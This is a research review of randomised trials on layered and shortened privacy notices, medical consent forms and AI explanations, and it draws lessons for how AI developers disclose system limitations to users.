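Expert readers could make a system safer or correct the public's general opinion of it. They cannot tell a user which particular answers are wrong, so their work could bring overall trust closer to the system's reliability without making users better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

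### Predictions, and the signs of a ritual

The two cases lead to different predictions about the results of a randomised trial.

| Measure | If layering works | If layering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Opening lower layers | People with a particular need open the relevant part | Almost nobody opens them, whatever they need |
| Comprehension | Scores rise on first-layer facts and do not fall on the rest | Scores stay flat, or rise only on facts that the developer put on top |
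| Felt understanding | Rises only when scores rise | Rises without any change in scores |
| Trust | Rises or falls with the facts disclosed | Rises whatever the facts are |
| Reliance | People follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones | People follow the same answers as before, or more or fewer of all of them |

Benefits through experts call for separate evidence, such as investigations, corrections and changes to a product after publication.

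Another contributor to The Regulatory Review, who agrees that disclosure usually fails, calls it a "fig leaf" and wants regulation that protects consumers directly. Whether a disclosure is an empty ritual should not depend on guesses about a company's motives, however. A tiered disclosure is a *ritual* for a group of users if:

- its lower layers stay unopened;
- users feel that they understand the system better, but do not score higher on comprehension questions; and
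- their attitudes to the system change, but their reliance does not.

None of these signs is enough on its own. Users may leave a lower layer closed because the first layer answered their question, and their reliance may stay the same because it was already appropriate.

Two disclosures outside AI show why the definition needs both comprehension and behaviour. In Mexico, parents judged their children's weight more accurately after receiving information about it, but did not significantly change their behaviour. At Starbucks, calorie labels reduced the calories in an average purchase by 6%, although a survey found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of calorie counts. Neither disclosure was a ritual, because each changed either comprehension or behaviour. A system card could also be a ritual for the public but useful to auditors.

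## Experiments on layered and shortened privacy notices

Several large companies, including Microsoft and IBM, had layered privacy notices by 2005, and researchers have since tested notice formats on thousands of people. These experiments are evidence about AI only by analogy, but some compare a layered notice with a single text that gives the same facts about a company. Very few studies of AI disclosures make this kind of comparison.

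### Facts missing from the first layer

The closest test of layering took place in late 2008. For *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues recruited 749 internet users through Craigslist and personal contacts and showed each of them one of 15 privacy policies. The policies came from six companies, all renamed "Acme". Six were the ordinary full texts, and another six were reports from Privacy Finder, a tool that turned a company's practices into standard bullet points. The remaining three, for Microsoft, IBM and the publisher O'Reilly, were layered notices, with one screen of short text under standard headings and a link to the full policy.

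Participants had to answer four multiple-choice questions about their policy. The task gave them a reason to consult the notice, which few people do in ordinary life, but did not require them to open the lower layer.

Readers of layered notices took an average of 4.0 minutes to work out whether the policy had a link for leaving the company's marketing list, compared with 5.4 minutes for readers of the full text. But they were less accurate when the answer was not in the first layer. When asked whether the site used cookies, 78% of them answered correctly, compared with 91% of all participants.

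The 91% includes companies that had no layered version, so comparing two versions of the same company's policy is fairer. Each cell in this table shows the share of correct answers, first with the full text and then with the layered notice.

| Question | Microsoft | IBM | O'Reilly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the site use cookies? | 96% / 86% | 86% / 69% | 100% / 80% |
| Is there a link for leaving the email list? | 33% / 18% | 29% / 19% | 93% / 92% |
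| Can the company share email addresses for marketing? | 49% / 52% | 67% / 56% | 50% / 62% |
| Can it use phone numbers for telemarketing? | 41% / 16% | 42% / 33% | 26% / 34% |

Each version had only about 50 readers, so a single gap of ten points could easily be due to chance. The most consistent result was on the cookie question, where readers of all three layered notices did worse. IBM's first layer mentioned cookies only to tell readers they could turn them off in their browser. Readers had to infer that the site used them or find a direct statement in the full policy.

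The wording of the first layer explains most of the spread on the email question, where the three layered notices scored 18%, 19% and 92%. Microsoft's notice contained the link, but it was labelled "Web form" and sat in a passage about where to find more information, so a reader had to click to discover what the form was for. IBM's notice had no link, so the right answer was "no", but a careful reader would have had to search the lower layer to be sure. O'Reilly's notice stated the option plainly. The researchers had written it for an earlier study, following published guidance on layered policies.

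Some people with IBM's notice may have chosen "does not say" when they meant "no". Counting those answers as correct changed the statistical conclusions only on telemarketing, so that result is less secure. It appears to count against layering, since 28% of people with layered notices answered correctly, compared with 39% of people with full texts and 33% expected from random guessing.

McDonald and colleagues inferred from the wrong answers that few people continued to the full policy. They concluded that a layered notice effectively hides information unless its author can identify every topic users care about and fit them all on one page. The Privacy Finder reports did better on telemarketing, at 61%, because their format required each company to state whether it telemarkets. Privacy Finder reports normally have expandable layers, but the researchers put everything on one page for this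 experiment because people in earlier tests had rarely expanded them.

### What a summary adds and displaces

A larger set of trials shows when a summary helps and what drawbacks it can have. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) reports six online experiments for the UK government. The 7,953 participants matched the UK population in age, gender and region. They knew they would be asked questions and earned about 10p for each correct answer. Where the full text was behind a link, opening it was optional.

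In five of the experiments, the main measure was a score on eight comprehension questions. The table shows how each new format changed the average score relative to a version based on common business practice.

| Document | Formats that raised the score | Formats with no significant effect | Formats that lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing shop's terms | Question-and-answer summary (+36.0%), summary with icons (+33.9%), full terms in a scrolling box (+26.3%) | None | None |
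| Price comparison site's privacy policy | Explanations that popped up as people filled in a form (+8.9%), summary with icons (+6.8%) | Expandable headings (−4.2%) | None |
| Social media privacy policy | None | Examples about a user called Sam, boxes for opting in and out | Icons throughout the text (−7.7%) |
| Mobile phone contract | None | Text cut by half, the same text with emoji, the same text with a summary table | None |
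| Room-sharing site's terms | None | Simpler wording, worked examples, interactive slider | None |

Gains were by far the largest at the clothing shop. Its standard page, unlike the others in the table, put all the terms behind a link, and visitors averaged only 3.4 correct answers out of eight. With either summary, the average was about 4.6. The summaries covered four key terms, and scores on those terms rose by 80.7%, while scores on the other terms did not fall. Displaying the full terms in a box also helped, so part of the benefit came from removing the click.

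In the mobile phone experiment, everyone had the full terms on the page. Adding a seven-point summary table to the shortened terms raised scores by 7.3% on the five questions the table answered, but lowered them by 6.9% on the three it didn't answer. The overall score hardly changed, but people who saw the table trusted the company more and felt more confident that they understood the contract.

This resembles a ritual, in which people feel better informed without knowing more, except that these readers did learn the terms in the table. Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on which terms the company put there. The Behavioural Insights Team cautions that with so many secondary comparisons, some of these smaller effects could be due to chance, and this applies to the losses as well as the gains.

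The price comparison site tested a summary its designers called "layered", but the design was weaker than the one in the 2008 study. The standard page showed the key points in a paragraph. The layered version hid each of the seven points under a heading, so visitors had to click seven times to see them all. Scores on those points fell by 8.2%, a result of borderline statistical significance. The pop-up explanations worked better. Their clearest effect was on facts found only in the full policy, where scores rose by 10.0%, although no more people opened that policy than before. The researchers guess that the pop-ups made people more careful in general.

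### Who opens the lower layer

The remaining experiment tested ways to get more people to open an online retailer's privacy policy. About 16% opened it when the invitation used the usual wording. Adding a "5 min read" tag doubled this to about 33%, and telling people it was their last chance to read the policy before signing up also increased the share. Comprehension rose in every group, but it differed between groups even among people who had never opened the policy. The researchers could not explain this difference, so the experiment is weaker evidence about comprehension than about how many people open the policy.

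Even 16% may be high, since these people expected a paid quiz. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) cites browsing data from outside the laboratory, in which only one or two software shoppers in a thousand opened a licence agreement.

Ebert, Ackermann and Scheppler (2021), in *Bolder is Better*, came closer to ordinary conditions by hiding the purpose of their experiment. They asked 2,274 members of a German online panel to try a fictitious fitness app and comment on its usability. They did not tell participants to read the app's privacy notice, which had fewer than 60 words. One group could open the notice through a link, another saw it on a separate screen, and a third saw it in parts at the bottom of screens about related features. A control group had no notice. Afterwards, everyone answered eight questions about what the app did with their data.

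The researchers analysed results from 652 people in the link group, of whom only 16 (2.5%) opened the notice. This table compares that rate with rates from experiments in which people had more reason to look.

| Experiment | What participants knew or had to do | Share who opened the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness app | Thought they were testing an app | 2.5% |
| Price comparison site | Expected questions, with pay for correct answers | About 10% |
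| Retailer, usual wording | Expected questions, with pay for correct answers | About 16% |
| Retailer, "5 min read" tag | Expected questions, with pay for correct answers | About 33% |
| Privacy label with a link to the policy | Had to spend at least 90 seconds on the policy, then use it to answer questions | 90% |

The last row comes from Méndez and Such (2026), *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies*. These experiments also differ in other ways, including text length and link prominence. Still, the range from 2.5% to 90% is a reason not to use a laboratory opening rate to predict how many customers will read a system card.

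In the fitness app, people who saw the notice on its own screen, where they couldn't miss it, correctly answered an average of 2.24 more questions than the control group, who were guessing. The gain was 1.10 for the notice split across several screens and 0.09 for the link. Ebert and colleagues had expected the split notice to work best because each part appeared next to the feature it described. It may have done worse than the separate screen because participants spent only two or three seconds reading it, compared with about 8 to 11 seconds on the separate screen.

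Half of the notices described harmless practices, such as encrypting location data and keeping it on the phone. The others described intrusive ones, such as sharing that data with advertisers. The control group, who had read nothing, guessed that the app's practices were much closer to the harmless version. Trust in the app fell by 1.33 points on a six-point scale when the intrusive notice had its own screen, but did not differ detectably from the control group's when the notice was behind a link.

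This is the best evidence in these experiments that a prominent first layer can bring trust closer to the facts. The effect went only one way, because notices about harmless practices did not raise trust significantly. Participants also only said whether they intended to use the app, without having to hand over any data, and they saw the app on a computer instead of a phone.

### Shorter and clearer wording

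Other experiments kept the notice in view and changed how it was written. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, had a market research firm run a survey about risky sexual behaviour, a subject where people have good reason to care who sees their answers. The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes an early version, in which respondents believed the survey would help researchers develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. They saw one of six privacy notices or, in a control group, a blank screen. The notices stated the same policy but followed recommended practices, such as clear titles, concrete examples and a readable font, to different degrees. The study also tested warning labels, which, according to the abstract posted by Public Citizen, listed only the practices people would least expect.

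The simplified formats had little or no effect on comprehension, willingness to reveal personal information, or beliefs about privacy rights. Chilton told a conference that respondents were pleased with a policy that openly allowed the sale of their answers to insurance companies, and that people who saw a blank screen were also satisfied.

Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that such disclosures fail, so the two professors circulated a draft of the paper before they collected the data. This makes it harder to dismiss the result as an interpretation chosen to fit the book. But Ben-Shahar's later testimony to Congress, *The Failure of Transparency* (2017), went further than the published paper. It called disclosures "an empty ritual" and said that simplification had no effect at all, because people do not read the warning in any format. If that explanation is right, the experiment provides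 little evidence about whether a clear notice helps someone who does read it.

The UK trials help with that question because their participants had a small financial reason to read. Cutting the mobile phone contract from 1,440 words to 700 did not significantly change comprehension, although it made people more confident. Simpler wording did not help the average user of the room-sharing site either. It raised scores by 16.9% among people with few or no qualifications, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, and the benefit disappeared when they used a broader definition of lower education.

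More detail can also fail to change people's minds. The University of Chicago Law School also reports an experiment in which Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed policy excerpts to 1,441 American users of email and social media. Some read vague descriptions of how Google analysed emails or how Facebook recognised faces, and others read explicit ones. The two groups had the same views about what they had agreed to, despite evidence that they had read the text closely. Strahilevitz suggested that people combine a policy with what they already believe about companies and the law.

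The warning labels' failure is hard to reconcile with the fitness app's success, since both put alarming practices in a short, visible notice. Some of the outcomes were different, as the warning label study measured what people revealed in a survey, while the fitness app study measured what they remembered about the app and what they thought of it. But both studies also tested comprehension, and those results conflict. This may be because the fitness app experiment compared a notice that people saw with one that almost nobody opened, which is a much bigger contrast than between two styles of writing.

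### Formats that people prefer

Two studies from 2026 found that readers can strongly prefer one format over another even when they learn about the same amount from each. In *Designing for Understanding*, Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026) tracked the eye movements of 48 people, mostly students, who thought they were testing a new social network. After a mock sign-up, participants were shown a privacy policy of about 2,000 words, which they could read or skim. Some saw continuous scrolling text, some saw collapsible sections with only the titles showing, and others saw the same sections with a one-sentence preview of each.

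Participants answered 63% of the knowledge questions correctly, with no significant difference between formats. Plain collapsible sections nevertheless got the best ratings, averaging 7.25 for satisfaction, compared with 5.35 for the version with previews and 5.12 for scrolling text. But eye-tracking showed that people using the plain collapsible version jumped between sections and skipped many of them, whereas those with previews followed a more orderly path. All three groups said they had been about equally careful.

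Each group had 15 to 17 people, so the study was likely to detect only a very large difference in comprehension. It is therefore weak evidence that the formats are equally good, but it does show that measuring satisfaction is a poor substitute for testing comprehension. People who looked at the text for longer tended to score higher, although the correlation was moderate (0.33), and people who already cared about privacy may have both looked longer and known more.

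Méndez and Such had far more participants, with 454 UK adults in the final analysis. They used the real privacy policies of OpenAI and TikTok in five formats:

- the original text;
- an interactive table modelled on a nutrition label;
- the same table with a link to the full text;
- a scroll-driven version, in which animations explained the policy beside the full text as the reader moved down the page; and
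- the interactive chart from the end of the scroll-driven version, without the animations.

Participants had to spend at least 90 seconds on the policy before they could continue. They could then go back to it while answering eight true-or-false questions, so the test measured how well they could find and interpret information rather than how much they remembered.

Average accuracy was between 73% and 78% in every format, compared with 50% for guessing. Readers scored 2.5 percentage points higher with the table without a link than with the scroll-driven version. They scored about the same with the table with a link, the format most like a layered notice, as with the scroll-driven version. Readers found the original text less clear, less engaging and more tiring than the scroll-driven version, but understood it about as well. Changes in trust were too small and uncertain to show a difference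 between the formats.

Scores depended much more on which company's policy people read than on its format. They were considerably higher for TikTok than for OpenAI, even though TikTok's policy was more than twice as long. The questions were worded the same for both companies, but the correct answers sometimes differed, so the questions may have been easier for TikTok.

Other experiments also found a gap between how informed people felt and how informed they were. In the 2008 study, people with layered notices were less accurate but more likely to say that their policy was easier to understand than most. At the price comparison site, the correlation between confidence and comprehension was only 0.02. A company that chose its AI disclosure by asking users which version they preferred could easily pick one that taught them no more than the others.

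### From privacy notices to AI

The findings about placement probably carry over to AI. If users rarely open a link to a 55-word notice, few will open one to a system card, and a limitation that appears only in the card will reach most of them secondhand or not at all. The mobile phone experiment also suggests a risk for AI summaries. A first layer that listed invented quotations and wrong dates might make users more alert to those errors but less likely to learn about others.

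A privacy notice, though, describes fixed practices, whereas an AI's reliability varies by case. If a fitness app sends location data to advertisers, it does so every time it is used, and a user who remembers this can decide once whether to install it. But a chatbot might give the right commission rate for one marketplace and the wrong one for another, in the same confident tone, and knowing its error rate would not help a user tell which answer was wrong.

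None of these experiments asked people to make that kind of judgement. In slides for a conference on marketing and public policy, Spurlino (2024) proposed scoring privacy notices by whether people make good decisions about accepting or rejecting a policy. This would test a notice better than measuring recall does, but each decision would still concern a whole policy. For AI, researchers would have to score many decisions about separate outputs from one system.

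Timing is another difference. People usually see a privacy notice once, at sign-up, so it can fill the screen for ten seconds without annoying them much. A chatbot that did this before every answer would be almost unusable, and users would probably learn to click past the notice.

The privacy experiments therefore apply best to facts about an AI system that don't change between answers, such as whether it can open live web pages. The marketplace seller could have learned this from a short notice that had a screen to itself.

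## Trials of shorter and summarised medical consent forms

People who join a medical study normally sign a consent form explaining its purpose, procedures and risks. Forms for international drug trials can run to 20 pages or more, and many readers miss basic points. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies and found that about a quarter of participants did not understand that they could withdraw at any time. Researchers have tested shorter and simpler forms since at least 1969. Like the privacy experiments, this research is evidence about AI only by analogy, but some of it involved patients making a real decision, often after staff had talked them through the form.

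### The key-information rule

The Common Rule, which governs US research with human subjects, now makes consent a tiered disclosure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), consent must begin with "a concise and focused presentation of the key information" that would help someone understand why they might or might not want to take part. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, points out that the consent as a whole must still give sufficient detail.

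The key information requirement took effect in January 2019, two years after the government published it, according to *How are US institutions implementing the new key information requirement?*. It applies to federally funded studies and is optional for others, as LeCompte and Young (2020) explain in *Revised Common Rule Changes to the Consent Process and Consent Form*.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials, has proposed adding the same wording to its own rules. Its draft guidance, *Key Information and Facilitating Understanding in Informed Consent* (March 2024), includes a sample summary for a hypothetical trial. The guidance recommends that the opening summary generally be no longer than a few pages and start with the most important points, which researchers could identify by asking prospective participants. Any required information that the summary omits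 must appear later in the form, and page numbers or hyperlinks can connect the two.

*Implementing a New Common Rule Requirement for Informed Consent* (Yu, Fischhoff and Krishnamurti, 2019) came closest to testing this format. The researchers recruited 495 people with asthma through an online work platform and gave each person one of five consent forms for a trial of an injectable asthma drug. Other people with asthma had already rated how much each statement would affect their decision to enrol. The researchers used those ratings to choose ten statements for a summary box and to divide the test questions into more and less relevant.

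| Version of the form | Approximate length | Correct on more relevant facts | Correct on less relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,000 words | 58.6% | 64.0% |
| Concise | 2,000 words | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Concise, with summary box on top | 2,200 words | 65.0% | 65.1% |
| Concise, most relevant sections first | 2,000 words | 62.6% | 60.8% |
| Concise, with each section on its own web page | 2,000 words | 61.8% | 62.7% |

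Only people who read the version with the summary box scored significantly higher on the more relevant facts than those who read the original. The questions were true-or-false, so guessing would have scored 50%. Even with the best version, people were unsure of much that mattered to them.

The box itself may have contributed little, since the form that included it was also about a third as long as the original. Scores were three percentage points (about a quarter of a question out of nine) higher with the box than with the concise form alone, a difference well within chance. The box's heading said that other patients had identified the information as important, and this may have helped as much as the box's position. Readers of the box did no worse on the less relevant facts, whereas a summary table in the UK mobile phone experiment seemed to lower scores on whatever it left out.

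### Three forms for one stroke trial

*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) compared three consent forms for the same study of a stroke prevention drug. The longest was the 21-page form that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb used in the real study, which ran in 30 countries. The researchers cut this to 14 pages by removing repetition, shortening sentences, putting the risks in tables and adding timelines of clinic visits. A health literacy firm then simplified the wording, for example by replacing "reimbursed" with "getting paid back". For the three-page form, the researchers adapted the FDA's summary template and made it easier to read.

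The researchers randomly assigned the forms to 334 adults from a US survey panel, recruiting extra people with less education and extra people from ethnic minorities. Participants imagined being patients considering the study. They knew the researchers would assess their comprehension, and timers on each page encouraged them to read everything. They could not look back at the form while answering 14 comprehension questions.

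| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average comprehension score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Identified the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood random assignment to treatment | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
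| Thought the form was too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |
| Wanted more about study procedures | 2.9% | 9.3% | 14.5% |

The medium form's average score was significantly higher than those of the other two forms. The short form averaged 3.6 points more than the long one, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers changed the length, reading level and layout together, so it is hard to tell why the medium form did better than the long one. Comparing the medium and short forms is more informative, because both used simple language, tables and timelines, but the short form had only about a third as many words. Everyone answered the same 14 questions, so people with the short form would have lost marks on any fact it left out or covered too briefly. Such gaps may be why more of them wanted extra detail about the procedures.

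The short form also stood alone, whereas the FDA designed its template to introduce a full form. The trial therefore shows what people might learn if they read only the first layer. They learned about as much from three pages as others did from 21, which is a good result for the summary, especially since people without a timer would probably skip much of a 21-page form. But they learned less than people who read a clear document of moderate length. This suggests that AI developers should also try rewriting a long, difficult system card, instead of only putting a summary on top.

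### The same idea with real patients

A much larger trial found no benefit from a shorter form. Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017) ran it within START, an international study that randomly assigned people with HIV to begin treatment early or later, and reported it in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms in the START trial*.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 clinics and other sites to use a standard consent form and another 77 to use a concise one. Each site used the same form for everyone, so staff could not mix up the two forms or carry explanations from one to the other. Patients completed a survey just after signing, and 4,229 gave usable answers.

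The main question was how the researchers would decide who got early treatment. With the standard form, 82.0% of patients correctly chose a random method, "like flipping a coin", compared with 80.2% with the concise form. After allowing for differences between sites, the estimated improvement with the concise form was less than one percentage point, with a plausible range from about four points worse to five better. The researchers had decided beforehand to count a loss of up to 7.5 points as no worse. The median overall score was 13 out of 16 with either form.

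Understanding varied more with other differences between sites and patients. At sites that always posted the form to patients before their visit, 86.0% answered the main question correctly, compared with 77.9% elsewhere. The gap shrank to about six points after the researchers adjusted for other factors, and posting the form may not have caused it, because sites had chosen their own practices. The gap by education was larger, with 73% of patients who had not finished high school answering correctly, compared with 93% of those with postgraduate education.

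### Why the results differ

Ezekiel Emanuel worked on both trials, but they differed in several ways that could explain the results. This table compares the long and medium stroke forms with the standard and concise START forms.

| | Stroke forms | START forms |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Survey panel members | Patients joining a study |
| Reduction in words | 44% | 69% |
| Change in reading level | Grade 10.7 to 6.0 | Grade 10.3 to 9.2 |
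| Discussion with staff | None | At every site, for an hour or more at nearly half of them |
| Understood random assignment | 57.3% to 73.8% | 82.0% to 80.2% |

START made the larger cut in length but hardly changed the reading level. Grady and colleagues had wanted simpler wording, but sponsors and review committees worried about leaving out required information. The difference between the trials suggests that cutting words helps little unless the remaining text is also easier to understand. In the UK experiments, however, simpler wording did not help the average reader of a room-sharing site's terms.

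Conversations with staff could also have hidden a real difference between the START forms. If a nurse explains random assignment until the patient understands it, the form matters less. Emanuel and colleagues accept that such discussions might remove all the differences they found.

Another possible cause is the standard paragraphs that local ethics committees often insist on adding, which average 463 words at an 11th-grade reading level, according to Emanuel and colleagues. START asked its sites to change the forms as little as possible, but any difficult text that a committee added to both forms would have made them more alike. Emanuel and colleagues used people who were not patients partly to avoid this problem. That makes their comparison cleaner, but it doesn't show how well an improved form would work after a committee had added its own text.

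The START survey also covered only people who had signed the consent form, so it would have missed anyone who found the standard form confusing and left without signing.

Earlier trials show a similar divide between simulated and real consent. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent, all from randomised trials. It expressed each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, to combine results from tests of different lengths. Across 11 studies, improved forms raised understanding by an average of 1.73 standard deviations. Taken literally, a typical reader of an improved form scored higher than about 96% of people given the ordinary one.

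The effect varied greatly between the studies in that average. It was 2.23 in simulated settings but 0.57 in real ones, where it was not clearly different from zero. It was 0.33 when a member of staff was present and 2.60 when none was.

The results look similar across all the review's trials of improved forms, including those that the researchers could not pool. Eight of the 15 simulated trials found a significant improvement, compared with one of the seven real ones. That one compared asking new mothers to opt out of a study with asking them to opt in, and did not test clearer writing. The other six tested simpler text or larger type, and the change in their average scores ranged from a loss of six percentage points to a gain of three.

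Longer conversations with patients had a significant positive effect in the pooled results, although the paper gives the effect size as 0.53 in one place and 1.03 in another. Multimedia had no significant effect, and a recent trial supports this finding. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,535 people to text alone or text with one of three kinds of video, and found no significant difference in consent rates or comprehension.

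People usually read AI disclosures without anyone to explain them, so in that respect the stroke experiment is a better guide than START. But AI users do not have timers on each page or expect a test afterwards. Fewer of them would read the text at all, so the improvement from clearer writing could be much smaller in everyday use.

### Moving general rights into a booklet

Much of the information in a consent form, such as the right to withdraw, is the same for every study. *A Booklet on Participants' Rights to Improve Consent for Clinical Research* (Benatar, Mortimer and colleagues, 2012) examined 21 forms used at a New Zealand hospital. Material on participants' rights made up 44% of the words on average, and it was harder to read than the descriptions of the studies. The researchers replaced this material with a simple booklet that could accompany any study's form.

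The researchers tested the booklet on 282 hospital inpatients, who agreed to read a consent form but did not know that questions would follow. One group received a standard form. Another received the booklet with a form that kept the original study description, and a third received the booklet with a simplified description.

| Correct answers | Standard form | Booklet and original study description | Booklet and simplified study description |
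|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' rights | 49% | 64% | 61% |
| The particular study | 55% | 60% | 64% |
| All questions | 52% | 62% | 62% |

The improvement on rights was statistically significant, but the differences on study details were not. Patients still struggled with some questions about their rights. Only 40% of those given the booklet correctly answered the question about confidentiality and access to their data, compared with 29% of those given the standard form.

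A third of the patients did not complete the questionnaire, and Māori patients were more than twice as likely as others to leave it unfinished. The results therefore provide little evidence about the people who may have found the material hardest. The booklet was also shorter and easier to read than the text it replaced, so the benefit may have come from the rewriting rather than from the use of a separate document.

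An AI developer could divide its disclosures in a similar way. A general guide could explain that chatbots invent quotations and sources, and the notice for a new model could cover only what had changed. The developer would not have to repeat the general warnings with each release, but users would have to read the guide at some point.

### Who reads past the summary

Emanuel and colleagues write that people "routinely ignore" the full consent form when it comes with a short summary. For this they cite Perrault and McCullock's (2019) *Concise Consent Forms Appreciated—Still Not Comprehended*, which tested something rather different. People about to take part in an online study saw a 71-word consent notice and could then either continue or learn more about the study and its ethical approval. All 429 participants continued.

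None of the 429 participants asked for more, so the true share who would in that setting is probably below 1%. On average, they understood only about half of the information in the 71 words, although they liked the process. Perrault said in an interview about the research, *Is 'Informed Consent' an Oxymoron?*, that about 15% of participants had written that they appreciated having the choice to ask for more.

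This is strong evidence that people skip an optional lower layer when little is at stake, but it only weakly supports general claims about medical consent because nobody in the study was deciding whether to take a drug.

*Informing Potential Participants about Research* (Kirkby, Calvert and colleagues, 2013) provides more relevant evidence, from patients aged 40 to 74 who were invited to join a real, low-risk study of blood pressure monitoring in the UK. Of the 192 people who responded to an emailed invitation, 106 opened no further information about the study, and 63 of those 106 still booked an appointment at a recruitment clinic.

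The researchers gave 44 of the others an interactive information sheet and recorded which parts they opened. The sheet listed common questions, each with up to three levels of detail. The second level had the same text as the standard paper sheet.

| Deepest level opened for any question | People (of 44) |
|---|---|
| None | 18 (41%) |
| First: brief answer | 18 (41%) |
| Second: standard detail | 4 (9%) |
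| Third: extra detail and links to evidence | 4 (9%) |

The median reading time was 57 seconds. Half of the group read the brief answers about risks and expenses, but only six people read the answer about whether they had to take part. This is some evidence that layering lets people find what concerns them. However, the group was small, and skipping the details carried little risk because a nurse would explain the study at the clinic before anyone gave consent.

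Understanding scores averaged 11 out of 15 both for people with the interactive sheet and for people who had opened nothing. Kirkby and colleagues suggest that people answered from general knowledge, since they did well on confidentiality and ethical review without reading those sections. If so, a form for a low-risk study might only need to highlight facts that people would not expect.

The same principle could help an AI developer choose what to put in the first layer of a disclosure. But the warning labels that Ben-Shahar and Chilton tested also followed it, and had little or no effect.

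Patients seem to like layered consent. *Consumer perspectives on simplified, layered consent for a low risk, but complex pragmatic trial* reports on focus groups and interviews with 24 people, mostly survivors of a serious bloodstream infection. They supported a short form with optional further information, chiefly because it gave them some control over how much to read before signing.

*Testing and Practical Implementation of a User-Friendly Personalized and Long-Term Electronic Informed Consent Prototype in Clinical Research* describes interviews about a layered electronic consent form. Some drug company representatives were cautious about the layers, and one thought inspectors would probably object because participants could consent without opening the extensive information. Almost all the ethics committee members in the study saw no problem with layers, but they wanted participants to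 know that more information was available.

### Feeling informed

In the stroke experiment, 95% of participants felt well or very well informed, while the average comprehension score was 71%. These percentages measure different things, so the 24-point gap does not precisely measure overconfidence. Comparing the three forms is more useful, because average scores differed by almost 14 points while the share who felt informed differed by only three. Among readers of the long form, 93% felt informed, yet fewer than a third could identify the drug's most common risk.

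Similarly, nearly 99% of patients in START were satisfied with how they had learned about the study, although almost one in five did not know that chance would decide their treatment. Lead investigators at 130 of the 154 sites were also optimistic, reporting that the average participant understood the study very well before consenting.

Patients' ratings of their own understanding sometimes rise with their scores. Those who received Benatar and colleagues' booklet scored higher and rated their understanding higher.

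Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, compared how well each participant felt they understood a procedure with how well they answered questions about it. They gave 275 Romanian adults a description of a minor diagnostic procedure, followed by eight questions. On average, participants scored 6.81 out of 8 and rated their own understanding at 4.22 out of 5. The correlation between scores and ratings was 0.35, so people who felt they understood more tended to score higher, but with many exceptions.

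The researchers recruited through Facebook, WhatsApp and personal emails, and about 70% of the participants had a university degree. Both averages were high, so the study is not good evidence that people generally overestimate their understanding. It does show that a person's confidence is a poor guide to what they know. Tănase and colleagues recommend that staff actively check whether patients have understood, which could mean asking them to repeat the main points before they sign.

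## Experiments on how much of an AI's reasoning to show

A consent form describes a whole study, whereas an AI's explanation usually concerns a single answer. The explanation could therefore help people decide whether that answer is right, which a general notice cannot do. Experiments on explanations provide direct evidence about reliance on AI, but they tend to show the explanation automatically instead of letting people choose to open it.

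### What an explanation adds to an answer

The latest pooled analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), used data on 4,589 participants to compare people who received explained AI advice with people who made decisions unaided. This comparison measures the combined value of the advice and the explanation. Separating the two requires another group that gets the advice without the explanation. An earlier meta-analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), found that explained advice improved people's performance, but that the explanations were not the main reason.

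Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the two effects within a single task. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The students first answered alone. They then saw the AI's answer, followed by an explanation, and could change their own answer after each. The explanation was either a few lines from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

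| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate but did not make them more confident. The explanation raised their confidence by a statistically significant amount, while their accuracy fell by one point, which could easily be due to chance. The explanation also did not help students recover from the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw its explanation.

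A study of 27 people could miss a modest benefit, but Cohen and colleagues found a similar result when they gave 100 students the same kind of puzzle. They divided the students into five groups. The group without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference between students who saw only the AI's answer and those who also saw an explanation, a heatmap or the probability it gave each option.

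Explanations can make people trust a system more. Participants in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) rated their trust at 3.99 out of 5 with full explanations and 3.41 without any. These ratings do not show whether the extra trust was deserved. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations led people to follow the AI more often without improving their decisions overall. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

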